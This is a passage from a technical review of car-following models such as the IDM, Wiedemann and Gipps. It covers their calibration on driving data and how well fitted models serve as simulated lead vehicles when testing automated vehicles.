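The driver now reacts at once to a slower car ahead. *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) fitted this and four other models to 42 drivers and found a median λ of 0.64 per second. At that value, the driver brakes an extra 6.4 m/s² when the car ahead is 10 m/s slower. This extra braking is the same at 10 metres as at 40, and in Zhu and colleagues' version it is zero beyond a cut-off distance, whose median was 42 metres. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) found that the model produces collisions for some parameter values. To prevent them, *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025) adds a safe-speed limit like that of Gipps, calculated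 with braking of 8 m/s².

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set headway automatically, often uses a linear law. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, two gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system responds:

dv/dt = k₁ · (u − v) + k₂ · (g − vT)

Apart from the standstill gap, this is the full velocity difference model with a linear V, where k₁ = λ and k₂ = 1/(τT). Unlike that model, this one has a lag before the command takes effect and a designer-set limit on how hard the system may brake. An assessor could use this equation to represent a lead vehicle whose driver has switched on cruise control. If the car ahead of it braked harder than the system's limit, the driver would have to take over, which the equation does not cover.

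### Waiting until a change is noticeable

Wiedemann's models assume that drivers don't respond to differences too small to see. A lead vehicle of width W, at gap g and closing speed Δv, appears to grow at a rate of roughly W · Δv / g², so halving the gap makes it appear to grow four times as fast at the same closing speed. The models divide driving into four regimes (free driving, approaching, following and emergency braking), and the driver moves between them when the gap or closing speed crosses a threshold. The commercial simulator PTV Vissim uses the 1999 version.

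Instead of one steady gap, this model has a band within which the driver is content:

closest gap = CC0 + CC1 · v

widest gap = CC0 + CC1 · v + CC2

In the Wiedemann model, CC0 is the standstill gap, CC1 is a time headway and CC2 is the width of the band in which the following gap varies. *Leader-Follower Identification with Vehicle-Following Calibration for Non-Lane-Based Traffic* (2024) lists values of 0.65 metres, 0.9 seconds and 4 metres, which put the band at 23 to 27 metres at 25 m/s. Within the band, the driver alternates between slight acceleration and braking, at 0.25 m/s² in the same parameter set. A lead vehicle that follows this model therefore varies its speed even when the car ahead of it holds a constant speed.

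When approaching a slower vehicle, the driver begins to slow about 8 metres before the band for every 1 m/s of closing speed, at a commonly used setting. *Self-Regulating Cars* (2025) describes the emergency regime as one in which the driver applies the maximum deceleration once the gap falls below a critical value. The assessor sets this maximum and therefore decides how hard such a lead vehicle can brake.

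### The Intelligent Driver Model, with a worked case

The IDM combines a desired speed, a desired gap and a response to closing speed in one smooth formula:

dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g\*/g)² ]

g\* = s₀ + vT + v · Δv / (2√(ab))

Here a is the maximum acceleration, b is the comfortable braking rate and g\* is the driver's desired gap. With no vehicle ahead, g is infinite and the driver accelerates gently towards v₀. As the actual gap g falls below g\*, the braking grows with the square of g\*/g.

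*Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) gives typical values for a car: a = 1.4 m/s², b = 2.0 m/s², T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m and v₀ = 33.3 m/s (120 km/h). At 25 m/s behind a car travelling at the same speed, the desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.5 = 39.5 metres. The steady gap is longer. The driver would still speed up on a free road, but at less than the maximum acceleration a, so a weaker braking term, and therefore a longer gap, is enough to hold the speed constant. Setting the acceleration to zero gives 39.5 / √(1 − 0.75⁴), or about 48 metres.

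Now suppose the front car is suddenly slower, as can happen in a simulation when another vehicle cuts in and takes its place. With the gap still at 48 metres, the formula gives these results:

| Vehicle ahead slower by | Desired gap g\* | IDM braking | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m/s | 54 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.04 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 77 m | 2.7 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 114 m | 7.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |

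In the bottom row, the IDM driver brakes at about seven times the required deceleration because the model accounts for comfortable braking and restoring the headway as well as avoiding contact.

The driver responds in a more measured way when approaching a stationary vehicle from further away. Treiber and colleagues show that the braking rate is then roughly B²/b, where B = v²/(2g) is the constant rate needed to stop in time and b is the comfortable rate. With b = 2 m/s², the driver brakes at only 0.5 m/s² when B is 1 m/s², so B increases. When B is 4 m/s², the driver brakes at 8 m/s². In both cases the braking rate then moves towards b.

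Zhu and colleagues tested their fitted models on driving data that they had not used for fitting, in which no real driver had crashed. The IDM and Gipps' model produced no collisions, while the Wiedemann model produced 4, Gazis-Herman-Rothery 40 and full velocity difference 50. Being crash-free makes the IDM useful for traffic simulation but, as Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, a poor tool for evaluating how safely people drive.

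To avoid crashes, an IDM driver sometimes brakes very hard. In one simulation by Kesting and colleagues, a car moves in 10 metres ahead of an IDM driver while both are travelling at 80 km/h. The formula gives a deceleration of about 16 m/s², which they cap at 8 m/s², the most they consider physically possible. Most people would ease off instead, trusting that the other driver is not about to make an emergency stop. An assessor who lets vehicles cut in ahead of an IDM lead vehicle will therefore subject the automated vehicle behind it to emergency stops that real drivers would not make.

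Kesting and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a second acceleration, a_CAH, which is just enough to avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead keeps its present acceleration. Where the IDM would brake harder than that, the driver follows a blend, with c = 0.99:

dv/dt = (1 − c) · a_IDM + c · [ a_CAH + b · tanh( (a_IDM − a_CAH) / b ) ]

In the 80 km/h cut-in, this reduces braking to about 2 m/s². When the car cutting in is also 30 km/h slower, the blend still correctly starts with near-maximum braking.

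An IDM lead vehicle therefore brakes hard only when something ahead makes it necessary, whatever the values of a, b, T and s₀. On a clear road at 25 m/s, this vehicle accelerates at just under 1 m/s². The one exception is again the desired speed, v₀. If the assessor abruptly lowers v₀ from 33.3 to 15 m/s at that speed, the vehicle brakes at 9.4 m/s², but this results from the fourth power in the formula and does not reflect how people slow down. Zhou and colleagues mention an improved version of the model that removes this effect.

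### Whether braking grows or fades along a line of vehicles

A line of vehicles is string stable if a small speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the next. In an unstable line the disturbance grows, so light braking at the front can bring vehicles further back to a standstill. String stability therefore determines how strongly speed changes further ahead affect the automated vehicle.

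For small disturbances there is a simple test. Near a steady state, every model with a steady gap and no delay or thresholds behaves like a linear one, with acceleration equal to A × (extra gap) − B × (extra own speed) − C × (closing speed). If the front car's speed swings back and forth at angular frequency ω, the follower's swing is larger or smaller by a factor whose square is

(A² + C²ω²) / [ (A − ω²)² + (B + C)²ω² ]

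This never exceeds 1 if B² + 2BC ≥ 2A. In the optimal-velocity model with a linear V, the condition becomes T ≥ 2τ, so a headway of 1.5 seconds requires a τ of at most 0.75 seconds. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* likewise gives a long τ or a steep V as the condition for instability. For the linear cruise-control law, the condition is k₂T² + 2k₁T ≥ 2.

In the worked IDM case at 25 m/s, A is 0.040, B is 0.144 and C is 0.362 (in units of metres and seconds). The left side of the condition is 0.125 and the right side is 0.080, so disturbances shrink, and faster ones shrink more. A swing that takes a minute passes through at 91% of its size, and one that takes 10 seconds at 49%. If the front car's speed varies by 2 m/s either way every 10 seconds, it brakes at up to 1.3 m/s², an IDM lead vehicle behind it at up to 0.6 m/s², and a second IDM vehicle behind that at up to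 0.3 m/s². An automated vehicle following either IDM vehicle therefore has an easier task than one directly behind the front car.

Some parameter values make the IDM amplify slow disturbances. The original IDM paper used a maximum acceleration, a, of only 0.73 m/s², partly to reproduce stop-and-go traffic. At 10 m/s with that paper's values, a swing lasting about 47 seconds grows by 3% per vehicle, which nearly doubles it over 20 vehicles. A 10-second swing still shrinks by almost half. Raising a makes the model more stable, and according to Zhou and colleagues, it is stable under nearly all plausible settings once a reaches about 1.5 m/s². They also write that raising b adds stability, but Treiber and colleagues state the opposite. The condition above supports Treiber and colleagues, since a larger b weakens the response to closing speed.

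Real lines of vehicles behave differently from either version. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments with up to 51 cars driving in a line, in which speed variation rose quickly over the first few cars and then levelled off. In the IDM, it rises slowly at first and faster further back. The first few cars matter most here because the lead vehicle is usually only one or two places behind the scripted or recorded front car. A lead vehicle that follows the plain IDM is therefore likely to vary its speed too little, though versions with random terms come closer to the experiments.

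Emergency stops are too large a disturbance for the linear test, but a step-by-step calculation can handle them. In this example, the front car brakes from 25 m/s to a standstill at 6 m/s², and the IDM driver from the worked example follows 48 metres behind as the lead vehicle. The IDM driver's braking passes 3 m/s² after a little over a second and peaks at just over 5 m/s² as the front car comes to rest. The front car stops in 52 metres, while the lead vehicle takes 98 metres and stops about 2 metres behind it.

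An automated vehicle 30 metres further back, reacting one second after the lead vehicle starts to slow, then needs to brake at only about 3 m/s², compared with 5.5 m/s² behind the scripted lead vehicle in the first example.

A human lead driver could make the automated vehicle's task harder instead of easier. Suppose the lead driver follows the front car at 25 metres, a headway of one second, and brakes 1.2 seconds late. This driver must brake at 6.6 m/s² to stop in time, harder than the front car did, and the automated vehicle must then brake at 6.0 m/s². Moving the IDM driver up to the same 25 metres closes only part of the difference. The automated vehicle would still need only about 4 m/s², because an IDM driver with no reaction delay starts braking immediately.

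Reaction delay may matter little in everyday traffic. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of a 25-car experiment which found that delay had a negligible effect on how fluctuations grew. An IDM lead vehicle could therefore be adequate for ordinary slowing but understate how abruptly some drivers stop in an emergency.

### The headways in the models and on the road

The parameter T looks like something an assessor could measure on the road and enter into the IDM, but that gives the wrong gap. With T at 1.5 seconds, the worked driver's steady headway at 25 m/s is 1.9 seconds. A headway of 1.5 seconds at that speed would require a T of about 1.16. A variant called IDM+ removes most of the discrepancy by letting only the stronger restraint act, either the speed or the gap:

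dv/dt = a · min[ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴, 1 − (g\*/g)² ]

The steady gap is then s₀ + vT, or 39.5 metres in the worked case.

Zhu and colleagues found that Shanghai drivers' measured headway averaged 1.80 seconds during steady following, while their fitted T averaged 0.88. This is partly because the formula produces an actual headway longer than T. At 20 m/s, that headway is 1.1 seconds with the average fitted parameters and 1.6 with the median ones. Measured headway and fitted T were only moderately correlated across drivers (0.44), and entering the measured values into the model made its gaps considerably less accurate.

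The Wiedemann model's common settings tend to make vehicles follow too closely. The band of 23 to 27 metres at 25 m/s is a headway of about one second. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) judged Vissim's default headways too aggressive compared with measured ones and replaced them with a measured distribution. *Self-Regulating Cars* set CC1 to 2 to 3 seconds and CC2 to 20 metres, which would allow gaps from 50 to 95 metres at 25 m/s. Readers therefore learn very little about how closely a lead vehicle follows if a study reports only that it "uses the Wiedemann model".

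In *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues (2024) treated the IDM's desired gap, g\*, as a safety threshold and measured how often drivers keep it. They used 3,395 stretches of car-following filmed by drones on a Dutch motorway and 136 from a driving simulator. They fitted the model to the driver in each stretch, then calculated the share of time in which the gap was at least g\*, the headway at least T and the speed no higher than v₀. The median share was 65% in the simulator and 55% or 58% on the motorway (the paper gives both figures). With IDM+ it was 50% in the simulator and 38% on the motorway. When they also made the fitting procedure match the desired gap, the IDM figures rose to about 90%.

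These percentages depend on the choice of model and parameters as well as on how drivers behave. The IDM and IDM+ figures come from the same recordings, so the drivers cannot account for the difference. In steady following, a driver who obeyed the IDM exactly would normally keep a gap larger than g\*, while one who obeyed IDM+ would keep a gap of exactly g\*, where any small drop counts as a violation. The 90% figure also depends on setting the comfortable braking rate, b, to 6 m/s², which Adjenughwure and colleagues consider close to emergency braking. A higher b shortens the desired gap, for example from 114 to 83 metres when b rises from 2 to 6 m/s² in the worked case where the vehicle ahead is 10 m/s slower.

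In the IDM, a gap shorter than g\* is also what triggers braking, so even a simulated IDM driver "violates" the threshold whenever the vehicle ahead slows sharply. The study does support the claim that people often follow more closely than the desired gap the IDM gives for ordinary braking rates. Adjenughwure and colleagues suggest letting simulated drivers violate the threshold part of the time.

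An assessor who wants some lead drivers to follow closely has to give those IDM drivers their own parameters, because starting them closer to the car in front doesn't keep them there. The driver in the worked example, placed 25 metres behind that car at 25 m/s, immediately brakes at 2.5 m/s² to open the gap, although nothing has happened ahead. To hold a one-second headway at that speed, the driver needs a T of about 0.75 seconds.

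## Fitting the models to data, and what a good fit shows

To make an IDM lead vehicle follow one second behind the vehicle ahead, or brake as late as some real drivers do, an assessor has to find parameter values that produce this behaviour. Calibration means choosing the values so that the model's output matches recorded driving. Most published calibrations measure how well the model follows another vehicle, because researchers built car-following models for that purpose. An assessor who uses the fitted model as a lead vehicle also needs to know whether it slows down as real drivers do.

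### From a recording to a set of parameters

Calibration starts with choosing trajectories. Hou, Kusari and Lin (2024), in *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*, took theirs from 160 people driving instrumented cars near Ann Arbor, Michigan. They selected stretches, mostly on highways, where the driver braked at least every 90 seconds and averaged no more than 40 km/h between brakings. A radar on the front bumper measured the gap. They started a new sequence whenever the vehicle ahead changed, which gave them 60. They dropped one with a faulty radar reading and three in which the driver was anticipating a merge from the next lane, leaving 56 sequences, or 1.94 hours of driving.

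Dropping the merges was reasonable, since none of the models has information about the next lane. But a real lead driver also slows for merging vehicles, and a model fitted without such events won't reproduce that slowing.

The next step is to simulate the driver. The simulated car starts at the recorded speed and gap, and the model controls it from then on, while the vehicle ahead moves exactly as it did in the recording. Errors carry over, so a simulated driver who brakes too late has a shorter gap at the next time step.

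The researcher then scores the result. Hou and colleagues used the relative error in the gap, averaged over all n time steps:

error = √( (1/n) · Σ [ (simulated gap − recorded gap) / recorded gap ]² )

*Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* explains that, with this relative error measure, a simulated gap 5 metres too long counts as a 100% error if the real gap was 5 metres, but only a 5% error if it was 100 metres. An absolute error in metres gives more weight to long gaps.

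Finally, a search program looks for the parameter values that give the lowest error. Hou and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm for 400 rounds. In each round, the algorithm kept the better sets of values, combined them and changed some at random.

The search always returns parameter values, even when the model fits badly. In one IDM calibration in *NOVA* (2026), three of the five parameters ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges: a desired speed of 40 m/s, a standstill gap of 0.5 metres and a comfortable braking rate of 6 m/s². A fitted value exactly at a limit reflects the researcher's choice of range rather than the data. The fit had an R² of −68%, which means that predicting the average would have been more accurate.

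### Gap, speed or acceleration

A researcher can also fit the model without a simulation, by giving it the real gap and speeds at each recorded moment and comparing its acceleration with the real one. Treiber and Kesting (2013), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, fitted the IDM both ways to about five minutes of one person driving through a German city at rush hour. The last row of the table applies each set of fitted values to a case that was not in their study, in which the driver is travelling at 10 m/s with a 15-metre gap and the vehicle ahead is suddenly 5 m/s slower.

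| IDM parameter | Fitted to acceleration | Fitted to gap, absolute error | Fitted to gap, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ | 16.9 m/s | 16.1 m/s | 16.1 m/s |
| Time headway T | 1.02 s | 1.27 s | 1.20 s |
| Standstill gap s₀ | 1.56 m | 1.44 m | 1.53 m |
| Maximum acceleration a | 0.51 m/s² | 1.46 m/s² | 1.39 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking b | 1.47 m/s² | 0.63 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |
| Braking in the example | 3.3 m/s² | 9.2 m/s² | 8.6 m/s² |

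With the same driver, recording and model, the lead vehicle therefore brakes moderately or makes an emergency stop depending on how the researcher scored the error. Treiber and Kesting consider the maximum acceleration of 0.51 m/s² unrealistically low. This is a reason to prefer the gap-based values, but it doesn't show that braking at 9.2 m/s² is a realistic response to a sudden slowdown.

Treiber and Kesting advise against scoring a full simulation on speed or acceleration. Two drivers who follow the same car at 10 and 30 metres can have almost identical speeds throughout, so a speed score depends little on T or s₀. An acceleration score is also insensitive to the desired speed. The gap is more informative because it adds up all the earlier differences in speed. *Calibrating microscopic car following models for adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2020) describes earlier work in which fitting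 the gap generally kept speed errors small too, while fitting speed could leave large errors in position.

Acceleration has the further problem of measurement noise. Cameras record positions, and researchers calculate the rest from three successive positions x₁, x₂ and x₃:

speed = (x₃ − x₁) / (2Δt)

acceleration = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

Estimating acceleration from positions means dividing by Δt², which is 0.01 s² at ten measurements a second, so small position errors become large acceleration errors. If each position has an independent random error of 1 centimetre, the speed is typically wrong by 0.07 m/s and the acceleration by 2.4 m/s², about as much as the deceleration in ordinary braking. Smoothing removes much of this error, but it also reduces the peaks of real braking. A one-second burst of braking at 6 m/s² becomes 3 m/s² when averaged over two seconds.

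Real recordings can have worse faults than a centimetre of noise. In NGSIM, a widely used American collection of vehicle trajectories, Treiber and Kesting found negative speeds, negative gaps and vehicles that jumped backwards or sideways. They also found that a model's acceleration errors persist from one moment to the next, so the standard formulas for the uncertainty of the fitted values don't apply. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) deals with both problems by estimating the measurement noise separately and letting the driver's departures from the IDM carry over between time steps.

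### Five models in congested traffic

Hou and colleagues compared Gipps' model, the IDM, the IDM with the blend that softens its reaction to cut-ins, the optimal-velocity model and the full velocity difference model. They started with other researchers' published parameter values, mostly from faster traffic. Gipps' model did worst, mainly because its published standstill gap of 7.83 metres is far too long for a traffic jam.

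After refitting, all five models had similar errors, but their parameters differed much more. The IDM's time headway was 2.05 seconds and its comfortable braking rate was 0.50 m/s². The blended version has the same parameters, but their fitted values were 1.25 seconds and 1.30 m/s². In Gipps' model, the fitted planned braking rate was 10 m/s². These values make each model's gaps roughly right, but they are not measurements of how hard people in Ann Arbor like to brake.

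The two velocity-based models also hit the vehicle ahead in two of the 60 original sequences, although no real driver had crashed.

Video and pedal recordings helped explain errors common to all the models. Drivers often took their foot off the accelerator and coasted, while the models kept adjusting their speed. In very slow traffic, some drivers let the engine pull the car forward at up to 1.4 m/s without touching the accelerator. Early in a jam, one driver stopped 3.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, but later stopped just over half a metre behind it. The models always stopped at roughly the same distance.

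Another driver changed lanes into a short gap and did nothing to lengthen it. When the vehicle ahead braked, the driver had to brake hard. The models had begun opening the gap straight away, so they braked much more smoothly. An automated vehicle behind the real driver would have faced a sudden stop that none of the fitted models reproduced.

### Differences between drivers and within one driver

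Fitting one set of parameters to everyone produces an average driver. To see how much accuracy this loses, Chen and colleagues fitted the IDM to 487 episodes of close following by 56 drivers in their motorway simulator, first with the same desired time headway T for everyone and then with a separate value for each driver. Using separate values reduced the gap error from 0.336 to 0.285 on the episodes used for fitting. Most of this gain disappeared on held-out episodes, where the error fell only from 0.352 to 0.339 and just 27 of 49 drivers had a lower error.

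An average error is a poor guide to safety, so this doesn't show that the average driver is good enough. The individual fits implied a median headway of 1.6 seconds, with a range of 1.0 to 2.4 seconds even after leaving out the tenth of drivers with the shortest headways and the tenth with the longest.

Lead drivers with these headways would respond very differently to the earlier emergency stop, in which the front car brakes from 25 m/s at 6 m/s² and the lead driver reacts 1.2 seconds later. Here, each lead driver brakes just hard enough to stop in time, and the automated vehicle again follows 30 metres behind with a one-second delay.

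| Lead driver's headway | Lead driver must brake at | Automated vehicle must brake at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 6.6 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| 1.6 s | 5.0 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² |
| 2.4 s | 3.8 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |

An automated vehicle that never brakes harder than 5 m/s² would stop in time behind the median driver but would run into the driver who follows closely. A simulation with only median drivers would never produce this crash.

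Individual drivers also vary from one moment to the next. Of the variation in T that Chen and colleagues could not attribute to the experimental conditions, 16% was between drivers, 29% between different drives by the same person and 55% between episodes within one drive. Some of that last share is estimation error, because an episode could be as short as 15 seconds. The share fell to 38% when the analysis included only episodes of at least 30 seconds. Even so, giving each simulated driver a fixed T would leave out much of the variation.

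A model with a random term can represent this variation, but *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual error scores are misleading for such models. Suppose a driver meets the same traffic many times, and the gap at one moment averages 20 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres. Three models predict the correct average but different standard deviations. Their expected scores are given below, assuming normal distributions. Lower scores are better.

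| Spread in the model | Mean squared error of single runs | Squared error of the average run | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 16 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 4 m (correct) | 32 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 8 m | 80 | 16 | 2.6 |

Scoring single runs favours the model with no randomness, because any spread moves the runs further from the observation. Scoring the average run does not distinguish between the three models. Some researchers score only the simulated run closest to the recording, but the preferred amount of spread then depends on how many runs they simulate. The energy score avoids these problems. It takes the average distance between a simulated run and the observation, then subtracts half the average distance between two simulated runs, so it rewards spread only where real driving varies.

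Zhou and colleagues then fitted two random versions of the IDM to repeated runs by 11 drivers. One version adds noise to the acceleration and the other varies the desired headway. Of the simulation-based scores they tried, the energy score gave the best predictions of runs not used in the fitting. Both models still varied too little and failed to reproduce lasting disturbances. A better score can improve the fit only within the range of behaviour the model can produce.

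### Fitting individual vehicles and traffic together

Fitting a model to one follower and its recorded leader doesn't show how often the vehicle ahead slows down, which depends on the surrounding traffic. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to fit both the following behaviour and the surrounding traffic. The data came from one automated vehicle that recorded the vehicles around it while driving 10.15 kilometres of expressway in Changchun, China, in half an hour.

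They calibrated the Vissim simulation in two stages. First, they adjusted how many vehicles entered the road until the traffic density and the automated vehicle's average speed were about right. Then they adjusted the drivers' behaviour to match four figures: the average headway of surrounding vehicles, the average gap the automated vehicle used for lane changes, the average gap other vehicles used, and the number of cut-ins. To save time, they used 64 test simulations to identify the ten most influential parameters and ran a genetic algorithm on those alone.

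Hu and colleagues report that their new method's total error for individual vehicles was 83.53% lower than that of a method that fits only traffic flow, although their conclusion gives the improvement as 96.88%. The gain came from lane changes and cut-ins. For headways, the new method was not significantly better than the older one, or than no calibration at all. Their scoring also gives cut-ins a large influence on the total, because one too many or too few counts as a 100% error.

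For someone choosing a lead vehicle, this result is fairly weak. Better cut-ins help, since cut-ins determine which vehicle becomes the lead and at what distance. But the method matches only the average headway, and a driver with the right average headway can still brake too early, too late or too gently. The comparison also relied largely on the same measures that the second stage optimised.

Improving the match for individual vehicles made two of the traffic measures slightly worse. If simulated drivers leave longer gaps, for instance, fewer vehicles fit on the road. Across all measures, the remaining errors ranged from 9.0% to 27.4%. Errors of this size could matter a great deal, because Hu and colleagues cite another study in which a 20% error in reproducing interactions led to an error of up to 135% in the safety evaluation.

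### What "automatic" calibration leaves to the researcher

Hu and colleagues describe their procedure as fully automated, as do many others who publish calibration methods. Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, argue that such descriptions hide much manual work. Researchers have to choose each parameter's permitted range, decide which parameters to leave uncalibrated and set up the initial traffic, and papers rarely document these choices. Researchers also seldom test their methods against each other. Of the papers Hickert and colleagues reviewed that introduced a new method, only one compared it with more than one earlier method.

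Their remedy is AutoTune, a public benchmark whose published code fully specifies the method. It has three highway networks. The largest reproduces four miles of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, where cameras have tracked nearly every vehicle. The detailed results so far are for the smallest, a 1.3-kilometre stretch with an on-ramp, using eight minutes of synthetic traffic with 400 vehicles. Lower figures are better in every column.

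| Method | Error in vehicle counts | Error in distribution of headways | Error in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default settings | 5.06 | 30.7 | 39.8% |
| IDM fitted to individual trajectories | 5.93 | 27.8 | 32.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 | 23.4 | 9.6% |
| Random adjustment of all parameters at once (SPSA) | 3.59 | 23.5 | 18.1% |
| Repeated simulation of the whole road | 3.71 | 18.1 | 5.2% |

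The trajectory-fitted IDM was little better than the default settings, and its speed error varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points) that the difference may be due to chance. This method fits only the car-following parameters, and Hickert and colleagues found that methods that adjusted more kinds of parameter generally did better. Fitting a model carefully to how individual drivers follow does not guarantee realistic traffic, even on a short road.

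They also changed settings that researchers usually leave out of calibration, such as the simulation's time step. A 10% change could more than double the error in speeds. One likely reason is that SUMO by default uses the time step as every driver's reaction time. Two assessors could therefore use the same published model and parameters but simulate different lead-driver behavior. Adding 5% noise to the traffic measurements also made the calibrated simulation visibly worse.

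On the largest network, none of the methods adequately reproduced stop-and-go waves, in which traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up. In some simulations the waves disappeared. This is a serious fault for testing automated vehicles, because these waves are one of the main reasons a lead vehicle brakes.

### When the lead vehicle is itself automated

An automated vehicle will sometimes follow another automated vehicle or a car using adaptive cruise control. Manufacturers usually keep their control software secret, so researchers fit models to the vehicles' observed motion, as they do for human drivers.

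*Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (Favero and Elefteriadou, 2026) fits the IDM, a cruise-control model and eight machine-learning models to the acceleration of driverless shuttles, using about 4,000 seconds of data from Lake Nona in Orlando, Florida. The paper then simulates each fitted model behind the recorded leader and examines the model's errors, its stability and how closely its whole trajectory resembles the shuttle's.

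The IDM had low errors in acceleration, but its simulated speed was unstable, rising and falling in a way the real shuttle's did not. An assessor who checked only the acceleration error would have missed this and used an unrealistic lead vehicle in the simulation. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had the best overall score. Since the data come from slow shuttles at a single site, the ranking may not hold for automated cars on a motorway.

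Rao, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and Mathematical Modeling of Car-Following Behavior of Automated Vehicles*, tested the traffic-jam systems of a Mercedes, a Tesla and a Volvo. They fitted three models to each car's response to one pattern of leader speeds, then used the models to predict the car's acceleration under a different, randomised pattern. The old Gazis-Herman-Rothery equation did about as well as two newer models, one of which treats the gap like a spring with a damper. This test is closer than most to using a model as a lead vehicle, because it checks how the model speeds up and slows down in traffic it was not fitted to. However, it covers only low-speed driving, and a software update could make the fitted values obsolete.

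### Why following well does not ensure leading well

A model that follows well may not lead well, even though a lead driver is following someone too. Most calibrations measure error in the gap in front of the fitted vehicle, but the automated vehicle behind has to respond to the fitted vehicle's speed and braking.

Scoring simulated lead vehicles by gap error can strongly favour the wrong one. For example, two simulated vehicles might follow the same recorded front car, behind which the real driver kept a gap of 25 metres. The first copies the real driver's speed exactly but stays 5 metres too far back. Its gap error is 20%, yet the automated vehicle behind it faces the right speeds. The second has the correct average gap but adds a false cycle of braking and accelerating that repeats every two seconds and peaks at 2 m/s². This shifts its position by only 20 centimetres either way, so its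 gap error is less than 1%.

The gap matters indirectly, because it affects how hard a lead driver has to brake. In the emergency stop described above, with the same 1.2-second reaction, 5 extra metres of gap would reduce the braking the lead driver needs from 6.6 to 6.0 m/s².

The IDM and the full velocity difference model that Hou and colleagues refitted had similar gap errors in the recorded congestion, but they respond very differently when the vehicle ahead is suddenly much slower. Suppose the driver is travelling steadily at 10 m/s and the vehicle ahead is suddenly 5 m/s slower. The refitted IDM immediately brakes at 4.9 m/s². The refitted full velocity difference model at first hardly brakes at all, because the parameter search had reduced its response to closing speed to the lowest permitted value. Large speed differences were rare in the recorded congestion, so the data did little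 to constrain this response.

Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with the IDM's comfortable braking rate, b. Its fitted value ranged from 0.7 to 5.4 m/s² as they changed the error score, the smoothing, the choice of episodes or the form of the model, but their main conclusions stayed the same. If a driver approaching a stationary vehicle needs constant braking of 2 m/s² to stop in time, the IDM initially brakes at about 5.7 m/s² when b is 0.7 m/s², and at about 0.7 m/s² when b is 5.4 m/s².

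The most direct evidence against the inference comes from an experiment by Berghaus and colleagues (2021), which Chen and colleagues describe in their review. They fitted four car-following models to each driver in a simulator, then compared the models with the drivers' behaviour in an emergency-braking scenario that briefly shocked the drivers. All four models predicted weaker braking than the drivers used. As lead vehicles, those models would have made the automated vehicle's task too easy. Models can also brake too hard, as the IDM does when a vehicle cuts in.

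Errors in the lead vehicle's motion spread to the vehicles behind it. *Bi-scale Car-following Model Calibration for Corridor Based on Trajectory* (2023) analyses how a vehicle's acceleration error builds up in its speed and position and then passes to the vehicles that follow. Ordinary calibration doesn't measure the effect on those followers because it stops at the fitted vehicle.

### Checks that address the lead role

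A better validation would test the model on events left out of the fitting, preferably from different drivers. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) did this with its simulator data, calibrating on 22 randomly chosen participants and validating on the rest. The researcher would simulate the fitted model behind a recorded lead vehicle and compare its speed and braking with the real driver's. The useful quantities are how soon the braking starts, how hard it gets, how long it lasts and how much speed the vehicle loses. Hard braking needs a separate score, because hours of uneventful following would otherwise hide large errors in a few emergencies.

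The assessor could then test the effect on the automated vehicle directly by running the same driving software behind the recorded lead vehicle and then behind the fitted one, with the same front car and starting gap. If the automated vehicle's smallest gap, hardest braking and any collisions are similar in both runs, the fitted vehicle is an adequate replacement in those events. Unlike a gap score, this test would have shown that an IDM driver gave the automated vehicle an easier task in the earlier emergency stop than a late-braking human did.

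A random model must be run many times for each recorded event. If its simulated range for peak braking is supposed to contain 90% of real outcomes, about 90% of the recorded drivers' peak braking values should fall inside it. A close match between the recording and the best simulated run is very weak evidence, because a model with enough randomness will eventually produce one by luck. Comparing simulated crashes and near misses with recorded ones is a separate test of the whole traffic simulation.

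These checks need recordings that include both the lead vehicle and the car in front of it, which drones and roadside cameras can provide. Hard braking is more difficult to find. In the 6.6 hours of close following that Chen and colleagues analysed, participants braked harder than 3 m/s² for 1.1% of the time, or a little over four minutes.

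## Scripted braking: test protocols, assumed limits and recorded crashes

Hard braking is rare in recordings, so many assessors script it. The simplest stand-in for the lead vehicle holds a constant speed u₀ until a chosen moment, then brakes at a constant rate b until it stops. Stopping takes u₀/b seconds and u₀²/(2b) metres. From 25 m/s, a lead vehicle stops in 78 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s² and in 52 metres at 6 m/s².

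The assessor has to choose the speed, the braking rate, the starting gap and how quickly the braking builds up. The last of these is easy to overlook. If a lead vehicle at 25 m/s takes one second to reach a braking rate of 4 m/s², it travels about 12 metres further before stopping than one that brakes at that rate immediately. At a headway of one second, that is about half the starting gap.

### The lead vehicles in Euro NCAP's tests

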